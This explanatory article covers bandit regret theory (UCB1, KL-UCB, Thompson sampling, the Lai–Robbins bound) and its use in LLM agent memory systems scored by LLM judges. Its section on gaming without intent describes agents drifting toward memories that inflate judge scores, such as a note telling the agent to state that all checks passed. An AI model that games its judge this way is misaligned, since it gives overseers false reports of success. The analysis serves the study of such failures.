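# Logarithmic bandit regret when the reward is an LLM judge that the agent can influence

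## Bandits, regret, LLM judges and agent memory

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler deciding which of several machines with different hidden odds to play next. William R. Thompson took up the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and websites now face versions of it when they choose an advertisement or a headline to show. Over a long run, several standard algorithms guarantee that the reward lost while learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, so the loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

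Developers have since built bandit algorithms into systems based on large language models (LLMs). *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers, including work on choosing prompts, external tools and documents to retrieve. A bandit algorithm can also pick which notes from its past work an agent should consult on the next task, and the reward is then often another LLM's opinion of the result. The proofs of the logarithmic guarantee assume payoffs with fixed odds, and it is not obvious that the guarantee carries over when the payoff is an opinion of work the agent itself produced.

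### The bandit problem and regret

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic bandit problem. An algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm only, so it has to divide its rounds between trying arms it has little data on (exploration) and using the arm that has done best so far (exploitation). Each arm has its own reward distribution, and rewards are drawn from it independently. The rewards are stationary, meaning that these distributions do not change between rounds.

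For example, an agent might have two stored memories, A and B, and use one of them on each of 10,000 tasks. It truly succeeds on 60% of tasks with A and 50% with B, but the algorithm starts without either figure. Each memory is an arm, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Real agents often consult several memories at once, but using one keeps the arithmetic simple.

Regret is the expected loss compared with always using the best arm. An agent that used A throughout could expect 6,000 successes. One that used B throughout could expect 5,000, a regret of 1,000, and one that alternated between them would have a regret of 500. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. Then

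R(T) = Σ [μ(best) − μ(aₜ)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

The formula uses each arm's mean reward, not the reward actually drawn. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using the mean removes the luck of individual draws, so regret can never fall below zero. A lucky streak with B therefore does not count as a gain.

The difference between the best arm's mean and another arm's mean is that arm's gap, written Δ. Each use of an arm costs exactly its gap, so, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) show in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the expected regret is also

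E[R(T)] = Σ Δ(a) × E[N(a)], summed over arms,

where N(a) is the number of times the algorithm uses arm a. In the example only B has a gap, 0.1, so the regret is one tenth of the number of times the agent uses B. A claim of logarithmic regret is therefore a claim about how rarely an algorithm returns to the worse arms.

### How UCB and Thompson sampling choose

An algorithm that always uses the arm with the best estimate so far can pick a worse arm early and never switch. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe three arms with true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and an algorithm that starts by estimating each at 50%. If the third arm succeeds on its first two tries, the algorithm keeps using it. Its estimate settles near 70%, while the estimates for the two better arms stay at 50% because the algorithm never tries them.

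UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", avoids the trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The version called UCB1 gives every arm an index,

index(a) = average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has used the arm, and in each round it uses the arm with the highest index. Suppose the agent has used A 400 times with 240 successes and B 100 times with 50. A's index is 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81 and B's is 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93, so UCB1 uses B next in spite of its worse record. As B's count rises its bonus shrinks, and its turns become rarer. If the observed averages sat exactly at 60% and 50% throughout, B would get about 880 of the 10,000 tasks, for a regret of about 88 successes.

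Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm keeps a count of successes and a count of failures for each arm, both usually starting at one. The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve over the arm's possible success rates that narrows as the counts grow. In each round the algorithm draws one success rate at random from each arm's curve, uses the arm with the highest draw, and adds the outcome to that arm's counts. If arm A has 6 successes in 10 uses and arm B has 5 in 10, B's draw is higher about one time in three. If A has 60 in 100 and B has 50 in 100, B's draw is higher about 8% of the time. Russo and colleagues point out that the chance of choosing an arm equals the probability, given the record so far, that it is the best one. The algorithm therefore rarely uses an arm that is almost certainly worse.

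### An agent's memory loop

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model works through tasks, often by running code, querying databases or using other tools. The model's weights usually stay fixed once the agent is in use. Retraining is expensive, and many developers rent a closed model that they cannot retrain at all, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*. What can change is the memory bank, an external store of past episodes or of lessons drawn from them. Details vary between systems, but the loop usually runs like this:

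1. A task arrives, and the agent retrieves one or more memories from the bank. The ranking may rest on how closely a stored task resembles the new one, on a score that the memory has built up, or on both.
2. The text of those memories goes into the model's prompt, and the model works on the task.
3. A checker scores the result, either pass or fail or on a scale.
4. The agent credits that score to the memories it used, which changes their standing in later retrievals.
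5. The agent decides what to keep. It may store the new episode as a further memory, merge near-duplicates, or delete memories that have done badly.

A bandit algorithm can handle the choice in step 1 and the bookkeeping in step 4. For example, Wu and colleagues use a form of Thompson sampling for these steps.

Step 5 matters because storing everything bloats the memory bank, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that stale or false recall can be worse than none. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on an agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records. With a fixed bank of 100 correct examples, the agent answered 17% of questions correctly. When it stored every episode, the bank grew past 2,400 entries and accuracy fell to 13%. When it stored only episodes that matched the known right answer,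 accuracy rose to 39%. The likely cause is that a model given a memory of a very similar task tends to produce a very similar output, including any mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a deletion rule that resembles a crude bandit algorithm. The rule deletes a memory if the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average score of the tasks it was used for is at or below a threshold. The minimum count guards against discarding a memory after one or two unlucky tasks, but the rule still depends on where the scores come from.

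### Why a language model does the scoring

On a benchmark, the scores can come from an answer key, such as the tests a program must pass. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that a deployed agent usually has no key when it writes to memory. For a summary or a piece of creative writing, no definitive key exists.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a piece of work, together with instructions or a rubric, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) attributes the rise of LLM judges to problems with both human grading and older automatic metrics. Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Older automatic metrics are fast, but they compare an output with a fixed reference or rule, which open-ended tasks seldom have. An LLM judge costs little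 per verdict, and on many open-ended tasks its verdicts come close to those of human graders. Developers therefore use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning. In a memory loop, the judge may be a separate model or the agent's own model.

An ordinary LLM judge sees only the material it is given. If an agent reports that it has corrected a customer's record, the judge can read the report but cannot open the database. Newer judges, described by You et al., gather their own evidence by running code or inspecting files, but they cost more to run and the gains so far are uneven.

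Two numbers describe how a judge errs on pass-or-fail work. Its sensitivity is the probability that it passes correct work, and its leniency is the probability that it passes incorrect work. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the equivalent error rates from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge labels. They report that most evaluation pipelines instead treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. A standard bandit algorithm that learns from judge scores also treats them as the truth. UCB's bonus accounts only for chance error in a small sample, so it shrinks with every use of an arm, even if the judge has scored that arm too high every time.

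### True regret and judge regret

The memory loop therefore has two quantities that the basic bandit problem treats as one, true utility and judge score. A memory's true utility is the actual success rate when the agent uses it, which is 60% for A and 50% for B. The judge score is the reward that the judge reports and the algorithm learns from. A memory's inflation is its expected judge score minus its true utility. Asadolahi and colleagues define inflation in the same way for a single stored episode, as the grade it received minus its true worth.

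Each quantity has its own regret. Write u(a) for the true utility of memory a and s(a) for its expected judge score:

True regret = Σ [u(best) − u(aₜ)]

Judge regret = Σ [s(top) − s(aₜ)]

Here "best" means the memory with the highest true utility, and "top" means the one with the highest expected judge score. These may be different memories.

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the work done with A, which is accurate, and 70% of the work done with B, which is 20 percentage points too high. This is the earlier problem with A and B swapped, since the gap in judged success is again 0.1 but B is ahead. By the same idealised arithmetic, UCB1 uses A on about 880 tasks and B on about 9,120. Its judge regret is about 88, the same as before. Its true regret is about 912, close to the 1,000 it would have incurred by using B every time, and will grow by 0.1 on nearly every further task.

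Regret theorems for UCB and Thompson sampling bound regret measured in the rewards the algorithm receives. If those rewards are a judge's scores, the theorems bound judge regret, provided the scores satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Bounding true regret requires a further argument that relates it to judge regret.

Experiments by Xiong and colleagues show that deleting an agent's memories by score can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on where the scores come from. On an agent that classifies network attacks, their deletion rule raised accuracy from 63% to 68% when the scores were based on the correct answers. When an LLM supplied the scores, the same rule lowered accuracy from 61% to 53%, which they attributed to misjudged work and the loss of useful memories. On the hospital-records agent, deletion by LLM score left accuracy about the same. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini,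 a small model from 2024, and a current judge would presumably make fewer mistakes.

Both definitions of regret compare the agent with one that used a single memory throughout. This comparison is clear only if scores do not depend on the agent's earlier choices. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that regret becomes ambiguous when rewards depend on the player's past actions, because a player who had always chosen one arm might have received different rewards. A memory bank that stores the agent's own recent work can create this dependence.

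### Gaming without intent

The agent influences its judge through the prompt. A memory's text shapes the agent's answer, which the judge then scores. A memory can therefore raise the score either by helping the agent get more tasks right or by making its wrong answers more convincing. The algorithm receives only one number, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Selecting whatever scores well is enough to game the judge, even without intention or an outside attacker. Asadolahi and colleagues distinguish this problem from memory poisoning, in which an adversary plants misleading entries. In the case they study, the agent records its own wrong answer, a grader scores it too highly, and the agent later retrieves it as a trusted example. For example, a memory bank might hold one note that reads "recompute the totals before answering" and another that reads "end by stating that all checks have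 passed". If the second raises the pass rate more than the first, UCB and Thompson sampling will both come to favour it, and a strict enough deletion threshold will remove the note about the totals.

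## What Lai and Robbins proved and what the logarithmic upper bound assumes

Lai and Robbins (1985) proved the best-known theorem about logarithmic regret in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. It is a lower bound, showing that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit problem must, in the long run, have regret of at least a certain multiple of ln T. The theorem doesn't rule out far larger regret, so a developer who wants to promise that an agent's regret stays small needs an upper bound, which has to be proved for a particular algorithm.

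Lai and Robbins also constructed algorithms that match their lower bound as T tends to infinity, provided that the rewards have a known form, such as success or failure. But they gave no bound for any finite number of rounds, and their rules are generally hard to compute. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, a simple algorithm whose logarithmic bound holds after any number of rounds and for any fixed reward distributions between 0 and 1. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling later closed the gap between UCB1's bound and the lower bound.

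### The lower bound

No useful lower bound can cover every algorithm, because an algorithm that always uses memory A has no regret if A is the better memory. Lai and Robbins exclude such algorithms by requiring regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit problem in the class, so that R(T)/Tᵃ tends to zero for every a > 0. This condition is now usually called consistency. The algorithm that always uses A fails it, because its regret would be 0.1 × T if the two memories swapped success rates. An algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of T also fails.

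For rewards of 0 or 1, the theorem states that every consistent algorithm satisfies

lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ(best)), summed over the worse arms.

The "lim inf" means that, as T grows, the ratio on the left eventually stays above any number smaller than the sum on the right. The term kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two success rates p and q is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

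The quantity kl(0.5, 0.6) measures how fast evidence builds up against a 60% success rate when B actually succeeds on 50% of tasks. Each failure is 1.25 times as likely at 50% as at 60%, so it adds ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223 to the case for 50%. Each success is 1.2 times as likely at 60% as at 50%, so it subtracts ln(1.2) ≈ 0.182. Since B fails half the time, the average gain per use is about 0.0204.

Over 10,000 tasks, ln T is 9.21, so the formula gives 9.21/0.0204, or about 451 uses of B, and a regret of about 45 successes. After 451 uses, the evidence that B is below 60% has reached, on average, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1. This ratio equals the number of tasks because wrongly giving up on the better memory adds regret proportional to T. To keep regret low, the algorithm must therefore limit the probability of that mistake to roughly 1/T.

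### The most confusing alternative

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short modern proof. It compares the real problem with an alternative that the algorithm could easily confuse with it. In the real problem, memory A succeeds on 60% of tasks and memory B on 50%. In the alternative, A is unchanged but B succeeds on 61%, so B is the better memory. A consistent algorithm must use B rarely in the real problem and nearly all the time in the alternative, so it needs evidence about which problem it faces. Because A succeeds equally often in both, that evidence can only come from using B.

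The proof turns this into an inequality. Write N(B) for the number of times the algorithm uses B in the real problem. Then

E[N(B)] × kl(0.5, 0.61) ≥ kl(B's expected share of tasks in the real problem, B's expected share in the alternative).

The left side is the divergence between the full records of a run under the two problems. Only uses of B add to it, each by kl(0.5, 0.61) = 0.0248. The right side cannot be larger, because B's share of the tasks is calculated from the record, and a summary of the record cannot distinguish the two problems better than the full record does.

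Consistency then determines the size of the right side. In the real problem, B's share of uses tends to zero. In the alternative, A is the worse memory, so for any small a > 0 the algorithm eventually uses A fewer than Tᵃ times, and B's share falls short of 1 by less than Tᵃ/T. The divergence between these two shares is at least about (1 − a) ln T, less a constant. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the algorithm needs about ln T/0.0248 uses of B, or 371 at 10,000 tasks.

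It takes more uses of B to rule out an alternative in which B succeeds on 60.1% of tasks than one in which it succeeds on 61%. As B's imagined success rate falls towards 60%, the number of uses needed rises towards 451, the figure in the theorem. This limiting case is called the most confusing alternative.

The original proof changes B's success rate in the same way but compares likelihoods directly, and its result is stronger than a bound on the average. Lai and Robbins show that the probability of using B at least 99% as often as the formula requires tends to 1 as T grows, and the same holds for any other fraction below one. A consistent algorithm therefore cannot explore too little in most runs and make up the average by exploring heavily in a few.

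The agent also cannot stop testing B permanently after a fixed number of trials. A rule that tries each memory on 20 tasks and then permanently deletes the one with fewer successes would delete A, the better one, about one time in five. Its expected regret from then on would be roughly 0.02 per task, so its total regret would grow linearly with T.

### How much the formula says about 10,000 tasks

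The theorem describes a limit as T grows, so the 451 uses are not a strict minimum for a run of this length. Garivier and colleagues derive a version for finite T, which subtracts a term of order ln ln T. Because ln T itself grows slowly, this term matters on any horizon a developer is likely to see. In their simulation of Thompson sampling on six arms with low success rates, the regret was below the asymptotic line unless T was extremely large.

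They also show that regret grows in proportion to T during an initial phase, when an algorithm has too little data to tell the arms apart and so uses all of them about equally. Regret becomes logarithmic only after a transition, once further trials mostly confirm the results of earlier ones. With two arms at 50% and 49%, their theorem implies that any algorithm that chooses the best arm at least as often as random choice would must use the worse arm in at least a quarter of the first 625 or so rounds. With A and B, the theorem covers only the first six tasks, although simulations suggest that the initial phase usually lasts longer than the theorem can establish.

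Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may often not reach the logarithmic phase, especially with many arms. A large memory bank is a plausible example. Xiong and colleagues let one bank store every episode, and it grew past 2,400 entries. A bandit algorithm would need 2,400 tasks just to try each entry once.

### The UCB1 bound and its proof

For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB1 after any number of rounds T is at most

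8 Σ ln T / Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ(a), with both sums over the worse arms.

With A and B over 10,000 tasks, the first term is 8 × 9.21/0.1, or about 737 lost successes, and the second is about 0.4. The worst possible loss, from using B on every task, is 1,000, so the theorem rules out only the worst quarter of the range. For runs shorter than about 7,100 tasks it rules out nothing, because the bound is larger than the loss from always using B. The bound is far more informative at a million tasks, where it is about 1,105 lost successes against a possible 100,000.

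The proof has three steps and bounds the number of times UCB1 uses B. Auer and colleagues write UCB1's bonus as √(2 ln t / n), using t, the number of rounds so far, instead of T, so that the algorithm doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance.

By Hoeffding's inequality, if n rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, the probability that their average exceeds μ by c or more is at most exp(−2nc²). The same limit applies to the probability that the average falls below μ by c or more. Setting c equal to UCB1's bonus makes the limit exp(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴, which is one in a trillion at task 1,000.

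**How a mistaken choice can happen.** UCB1 chooses B only if B's index is at least as high as A's. For that, at least one of these must be true:

- A's average is below 0.6 by at least A's whole bonus.
- B's average is above 0.5 by at least B's whole bonus.
- B's bonus is more than half the gap, so more than 0.05.

If all three are false, A's index is above 0.6 and B's is below 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.6, so UCB1 chooses A.

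**The count.** B's bonus shrinks as the algorithm uses B. Once B has had 8 ln T/Δ² uses, or 7,368 in the example, its bonus is at most 0.05 and stays there for the rest of the run. A wide bonus can therefore explain no more than about 7,368 mistaken choices. The other two cases require an average to stray by a whole bonus, which is rare. The numbers of uses of A and B at task t are themselves random, so the proof adds up the probabilities for every possible pair of counts. There are fewer than t² pairs, and each contributes at most 2/t⁴, which makes at most 2/t² for task t. Summed over all tasks, however long the run, this comes to at most π²/3, or about 3.3 further uses. With one more for rounding up,

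E[N(B)] ≤ 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

and multiplying by the gap, 0.1, gives the bound on regret.

The result is loose because it covers the worst case that the concentration step permits. In that case, B keeps winning until its bonus has shrunk to half the gap, which would require A's average to be too low and B's too high, each by nearly a full bonus, throughout the run. When both averages equal their true values, as in the introduction, B is used only about 880 times.

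On a run this short, a cruder method such as ε-greedy may do better than UCB1. It picks an arm at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise uses the arm with the best average. With a probability of 10%, it would give B about 5% of the tasks once A was ahead, losing about 50 successes in 10,000 tasks. But the loss would keep growing at the same rate, reaching about 5,000 over a million tasks, compared with about 250 for UCB1 by the same idealised arithmetic. Auer and colleagues show that ε-greedy has logarithmic regret if the probability falls in proportion to 1/t, but setting the rate requires knowing a lower limit on the gap.

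### Algorithms that reach the lower bound

UCB1's bound and the lower bound both grow with ln T, but UCB1's bound of 737 is more than sixteen times the lower bound of 45. Part of the difference arises because UCB1's bonus is larger than necessary. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analyse a version of UCB whose bonus is about half the size, √((ln t + 3 ln ln t)/2n). The leading term for the number of mistaken uses falls to ln T/(2Δ²), which is 461 uses of B and 46 lost successes. The remaining terms still matter at this length. At 10,000 tasks, the 3 ln ln t in the bonus is 6.7, while ln t is 9.2. Garivier and Cappé recommend omitting the 3 ln ln t term in practice.

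Their main algorithm, KL-UCB, replaces the bonus altogether. Its index for an arm is the highest success rate q that the arm's record does not yet rule out, meaning the largest q for which

n × kl(average so far, q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t.

The divergence in the lower bound thus determines how far an arm's index exceeds its observed success rate. In the earlier UCB1 example, A has 240 successes in 400 uses and B has 50 in 100. With ln 10,000 again on the right-hand side, KL-UCB's indices are 0.701 for A and 0.705 for B, compared with 0.81 and 0.93 under UCB1. Both algorithms would use B next, but KL-UCB is much closer to going back to A.

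Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB's regret divided by ln T is, in the limit, at most Σ Δ(a)/kl(μ(a), μ(best)). The lower bound has the same expression, so no consistent algorithm can do better in the long run when rewards are 0 or 1. The upper bound also holds for other rewards between 0 and 1, such as a judge's score on a scale, but it may not be the best possible there. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) confirms that KL-UCB always has a smaller finite-time bound than UCB, which is the same method with the squared difference in place of the divergence.

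How much this helps depends on the success rates. Near 50% the two measures almost agree, which is why the tuned UCB's 461 uses are so close to 451. For arms at 90% and 80%, the leading term for KL-UCB is less than half that for the tuned UCB, because results vary less when they are nearly certain, so it takes fewer uses to detect a given difference.

Thompson sampling had no comparable guarantee for almost eighty years. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) bounded its regret for two arms by a quantity of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. This bound is logarithmic in T, but when the gap Δ is 0.1, the second term is 1,000 before constant factors. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that for rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound in the limit.

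The usual argument for UCB algorithms relies on the best arm's index seldom falling below that arm's true mean. It does not carry over directly to Thompson sampling, because a random draw for A falls below 60% about half the time, even after thousands of uses. Kaufmann and colleagues show that Thompson sampling very rarely goes for long without using the best arm. A's curve therefore becomes narrow, and B can have the higher draw only while its own curve is still wide.

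Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reach the same leading term by a different route. For any ε between 0 and 1, they bound the regret by

(1 + ε) Σ Δ(a) ln T / kl(μ(a), μ(best)) + a term of the order of K/ε².

Neither theorem gives a number for 10,000 tasks, because both contain constants that depend on the success rates. Thompson sampling starts from assumed probabilities for each arm's success rate, but Agrawal and Goyal stress that the theorem holds even if those assumptions are wrong, as long as each arm's rate is fixed. The same applies to an agent's memories, so the logarithmic bound still holds if the starting counts of one success and one failure are a poor guess.

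### The example with an honest reward

Suppose the agent's reward is honest, meaning that every judge score equals the true result. The figures for 10,000 tasks are then as follows.

| | Uses of B | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Using B on every task | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| UCB1, leading term of the theorem | 7,368 | 737 |
| UCB1, idealised run | 880 | 88 |
| UCB with the smaller bonus, leading term | 461 | 46 |
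| Lower bound, asymptotic formula | 451 | 45 |
| KL-UCB, idealised run | 304 | 30 |

The idealised runs hold both observed averages at their true values, and the KL-UCB run leaves out the 3 ln ln t term. The KL-UCB result falls below the "lower bound" without contradicting it, because the formula assumes that A's success rate is already known almost exactly. After about 9,700 uses, A's index is still 0.62, not 0.60, so B's index must rise slightly higher before B is chosen, and B gets fewer turns. Garivier and Cappé found the same thing in simulations of two arms with success rates of 90% and 80%, where KL-UCB stayed well below the asymptotic line over 20,000 rounds.

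All of these are averages over many runs, and single runs can differ widely. Garivier and Cappé explain that in most runs the algorithm soon ranks the arms correctly and its regret stays small. Occasionally the best arm returns low rewards early by chance, and the algorithm neglects it for a very long time. Regret in those rare runs is proportional to T, which affects the average so much that simulations with 1,000 runs or fewer gave unreliable results. The final comparison used 50,000 runs. A developer who deploys one agent with one memory bank gets a single run, and a bound on expected regret does not rule out a bad one.

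The bounds also depend heavily on the gap. If B succeeded on 59% of tasks instead of 50%, the leading term of UCB1's bound would rise to 7,368 lost successes, although using B on every task would lose only 100. The logarithmic bounds describe how regret grows with T when the gaps are fixed. Agrawal and Goyal prove that, whatever the gaps are, Thompson sampling's regret is at most of the order of √(KT ln T). No algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than the logarithmic factor, because for any algorithm and any T, some bandit problem makes regret at least of the order of √(KT).

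### The five premises

The upper bounds rest on five premises. Each one enters the UCB1 proof at an identifiable point.

1. **The set of arms is fixed and finite.** The proof counts mistaken uses separately for each worse arm and then adds them up. With 100 worse memories, all 10 percentage points behind the best, the leading term is about 73,700 lost successes, so the theorem says nothing useful about 10,000 tasks. The definition of regret needs the premise as well, because the best arm must be available from the first round to the last.

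2. **The observed reward is the one that regret counts.** The concentration step shows that an arm's average approaches the mean of the rewards the algorithm sees. The last line of the proof multiplies the number of mistaken uses by the gap in the rewards that matter. The proof writes both with the same Δ. If the algorithm sees judge scores, the gap that limits the count is a gap in judge scores, while the cost of each mistaken use is a gap in true utility.

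3. **Arms cannot alter their rewards.** One can picture each arm as a stack of face-down cards with a reward written on each. Using the arm turns over the next card. The proof adds up probabilities over every possible number of uses, and this works because the first 50 cards in B's stack are the same whether the algorithm reaches the fiftieth at task 200 or at task 5,000. If something could rewrite the cards in response to the algorithm's choices, the calculation would fail. The lower bound needs this premise too: Garivier and colleagues can credit every use of B with the same amount of evidence only because the distribution of a reward depends on the chosen arm and on nothing that happened before. Separate theorems cover arms that can manipulate their rewards by a limited total amount.

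4. **The reward distributions are stationary.** Hoeffding's inequality compares an arm's average with a single mean μ, and the limit of 8 ln T/Δ² uses assumes a single gap. If B improved halfway through the run, its average would still include the older, worse results, and its bonus would describe the uncertainty about a success rate that no longer existed. Changing rewards call for other algorithms, with other bounds.

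5. **The rewards are bounded, or at least have light tails.** The concentration step needs the probability of a large error to fall exponentially with the number of observations. That is where the 1/t⁴ comes from, and without it the sum over all tasks might not stay finite. Rewards between 0 and 1 are sufficient but not necessary. Garivier and Cappé need only an upper limit on what are called the exponential moments of the rewards, which rules out distributions where extreme values are too common, and they adapt KL-UCB to several kinds of unbounded reward.

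The fourth premise is stricter than the UCB1 proof requires. Auer and colleagues point out that rewards may depend on one another, both between arms and within one arm, as long as an arm's expected next reward, given its earlier rewards, is always μ. A judge whose scores varied more on some days than on others would not be stationary, but the bound would still hold if its average error were the same every day.

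The logarithmic upper bound assumes that each arm's mean reward stays fixed. In their conclusion, Auer and colleagues describe a more general problem in which each use of an arm moves it into a new state with a different reward, while unused arms stay the same. They did not know whether their method could be extended to this problem.

The fifth premise is easy to satisfy with an LLM judge. A pass-or-fail verdict is already 0 or 1, and dividing a mark out of ten by ten gives a number between 0 and 1.

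## Whether stored memories behave like bandit arms

The logarithmic bounds assume a fixed, finite set of arms, used one at a time. Memory banks rarely work like this, since agents add and delete memories during use, usually retrieve several at once, and may use a particular memory only a few times. How much a memory helps also depends on the task.

Developers have used bandit methods to manage agent memory. In four recent systems, U-Mem, MemRL, RetroAgent and CASCADE, the arms are individual memories. In three others, MemCon, AEL and LIMBO, the arms are different ways of using the memory bank, such as retrieving nothing or retrieving three entries. CASCADE has a regret bound, but it grows as a power of T rather than logarithmically.

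### How U-Mem learns which memories help

The memories in U-Mem, the system that Wu and colleagues built, are short pieces of advice that a language model extracts from earlier attempts. For each memory, U-Mem stores an estimated utility and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Together these define a normal (Gaussian) distribution. When a task arrives, U-Mem draws a utility at random from each memory's distribution and computes

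score = 0.9 × (similarity between memory and task) + 0.1 × (drawn utility).

It then gives the agent the three memories with the highest scores. For tasks with checkable answers, it keeps two stores, one for general procedures and one for specific corrections, and takes three memories from each.

U-Mem computes the reward by having the agent answer each task twice, with and without the memories. On maths and factual questions, it compares both answers with the answer key. The reward is 1 if only the answer with memories is correct, −1 if only the answer without them is correct, and 0 otherwise. A memory therefore gets no credit for a task the agent would have solved anyway. On open-ended tasks, an LLM judge compares the two answers, and the reward is 1 if it prefers the answer with memories and 0 if it doesn't. After each use, the memory's estimate moves towards the reward and its variance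 shrinks.

Wu and colleagues state that under this update "the utility converges to the true marginal gain provided by the memory". They don't prove this or claim a regret bound. The statement would hold if the agent always retrieved the memory alone and kept using it indefinitely on an unchanging mix of checkable tasks. But U-Mem gives the same reward to every memory in the prompt, so a memory's estimated utility can at best converge to the average gain from the groups in which it appeared.

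On open-ended tasks, the estimate would converge to how often the judge prefers the answers produced with memories. A memory with no effect would win about half of these comparisons, so its estimate would approach 0.5 instead of 0. This offset alone doesn't change the ranking, because it applies to every memory. But the ranking reflects the judge's preferences, which may not match true utility.

U-Mem also departs from the theorems' version of Thompson sampling by weighting similarity heavily. Suppose it retrieved one memory at a time and had already learned the exact utilities of A and B. A's utility advantage of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its score. If B's text is 0.02 closer to the tasks on the similarity scale, B's total score is 0.008 higher than A's, so U-Mem uses B every time and its regret grows in proportion to T. The weighting makes sense if similarity is a good guide to usefulness,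 but the logarithmic theorems don't cover it.

The learned estimates seem to help. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 37.8% correctly without memory, 47.8% with retrieval by similarity alone, and 52.4% with the full system. These answers are checkable, so the gains are in true utility. The gains were smaller on open-ended tasks, such as a rise from 45.1% to 49.3% on a test of following complicated instructions. Wu and colleagues scored those tasks with an LLM judge, GPT-5.1, so establishing whether true utility rose along with the judge scores would require human graders or objective checks.

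### What the other systems use as arms

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses stored episodes as arms. It shortlists the episodes most similar to the task and ranks them by a mix of similarity and a learned value. The reward comes from the environment, such as whether the agent's code runs correctly. After each task, the value of every episode used moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward. Because MemRL has no exploration bonus, it may never try a new memory that starts with a low value, as Wu and colleagues point out.

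Zhang and colleagues prove that MemRL's value estimate for an episode converges in expectation to the episode's true expected reward if the model is frozen and the mix of tasks stays the same. The proof doesn't limit how often the agent uses worse episodes, so it isn't a regret bound. The estimate also never settles, because the latest reward always carries the same weight. With a step size of 0.1, memory A's estimate would fluctuate around 60% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the agent kept updating both estimates, B's would be above A's about a quarter of the time, however long the run.

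The arms in *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are lessons that the agent writes after each attempt. Each lesson's score combines its similarity to the task, a record of task success that works much like an average, and a UCB bonus for lessons with few uses. *RetroAgent* shows that this score favours lessons that are relevant, useful or little tried, but gives no regret rate. The method also trains the model's weights during the same run, so a lesson may become less useful once the model has learned it, even if its text never changes.

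*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) stores only successful solutions. Given a new task, it shortlists solutions to similar tasks, and a neural network predicts how likely each is to lead to success. The algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction and picks the solution with the highest total. The environment then reports success or failure.

MemCon, AEL and LIMBO choose how to use the bank:

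- Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, give MemCon nine operations, including shallow retrieval, deep retrieval, reusing a past plan, deleting entries and doing nothing.
- Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, apply Thompson sampling to five retrieval policies. If all of them do badly, a language model writes a new policy, which becomes a further arm.
- Sharma, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *LIMBO*, combine four ways of replaying past work (none, full, compressed or retrieved) with different limits on computation.

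| System | Arm | Reward | Theoretical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Mem | A memory | Answer key, or a judge's preference | Utility converges to true gain (no proof) |
| MemRL | A stored episode | Result in the environment | Expected estimates converge |
| RetroAgent | A written lesson | Task success | Which lessons retrieval favours, with no rate |
| CASCADE | A past solution | Success or failure in the environment | Average regret tends to zero |
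| MemCon | A memory operation | Task success and speed | UCB1 bound for an idealised version only |
| AEL | A retrieval policy | Realised outcome | Reflection does no harm if the best policy is stable |
| LIMBO | A replay mode and compute limit | Correctness and cost | None |

Of the seven, only U-Mem learns the value of its arms from an LLM judge, so the difficulties below would arise even if the agent could not influence the reward.

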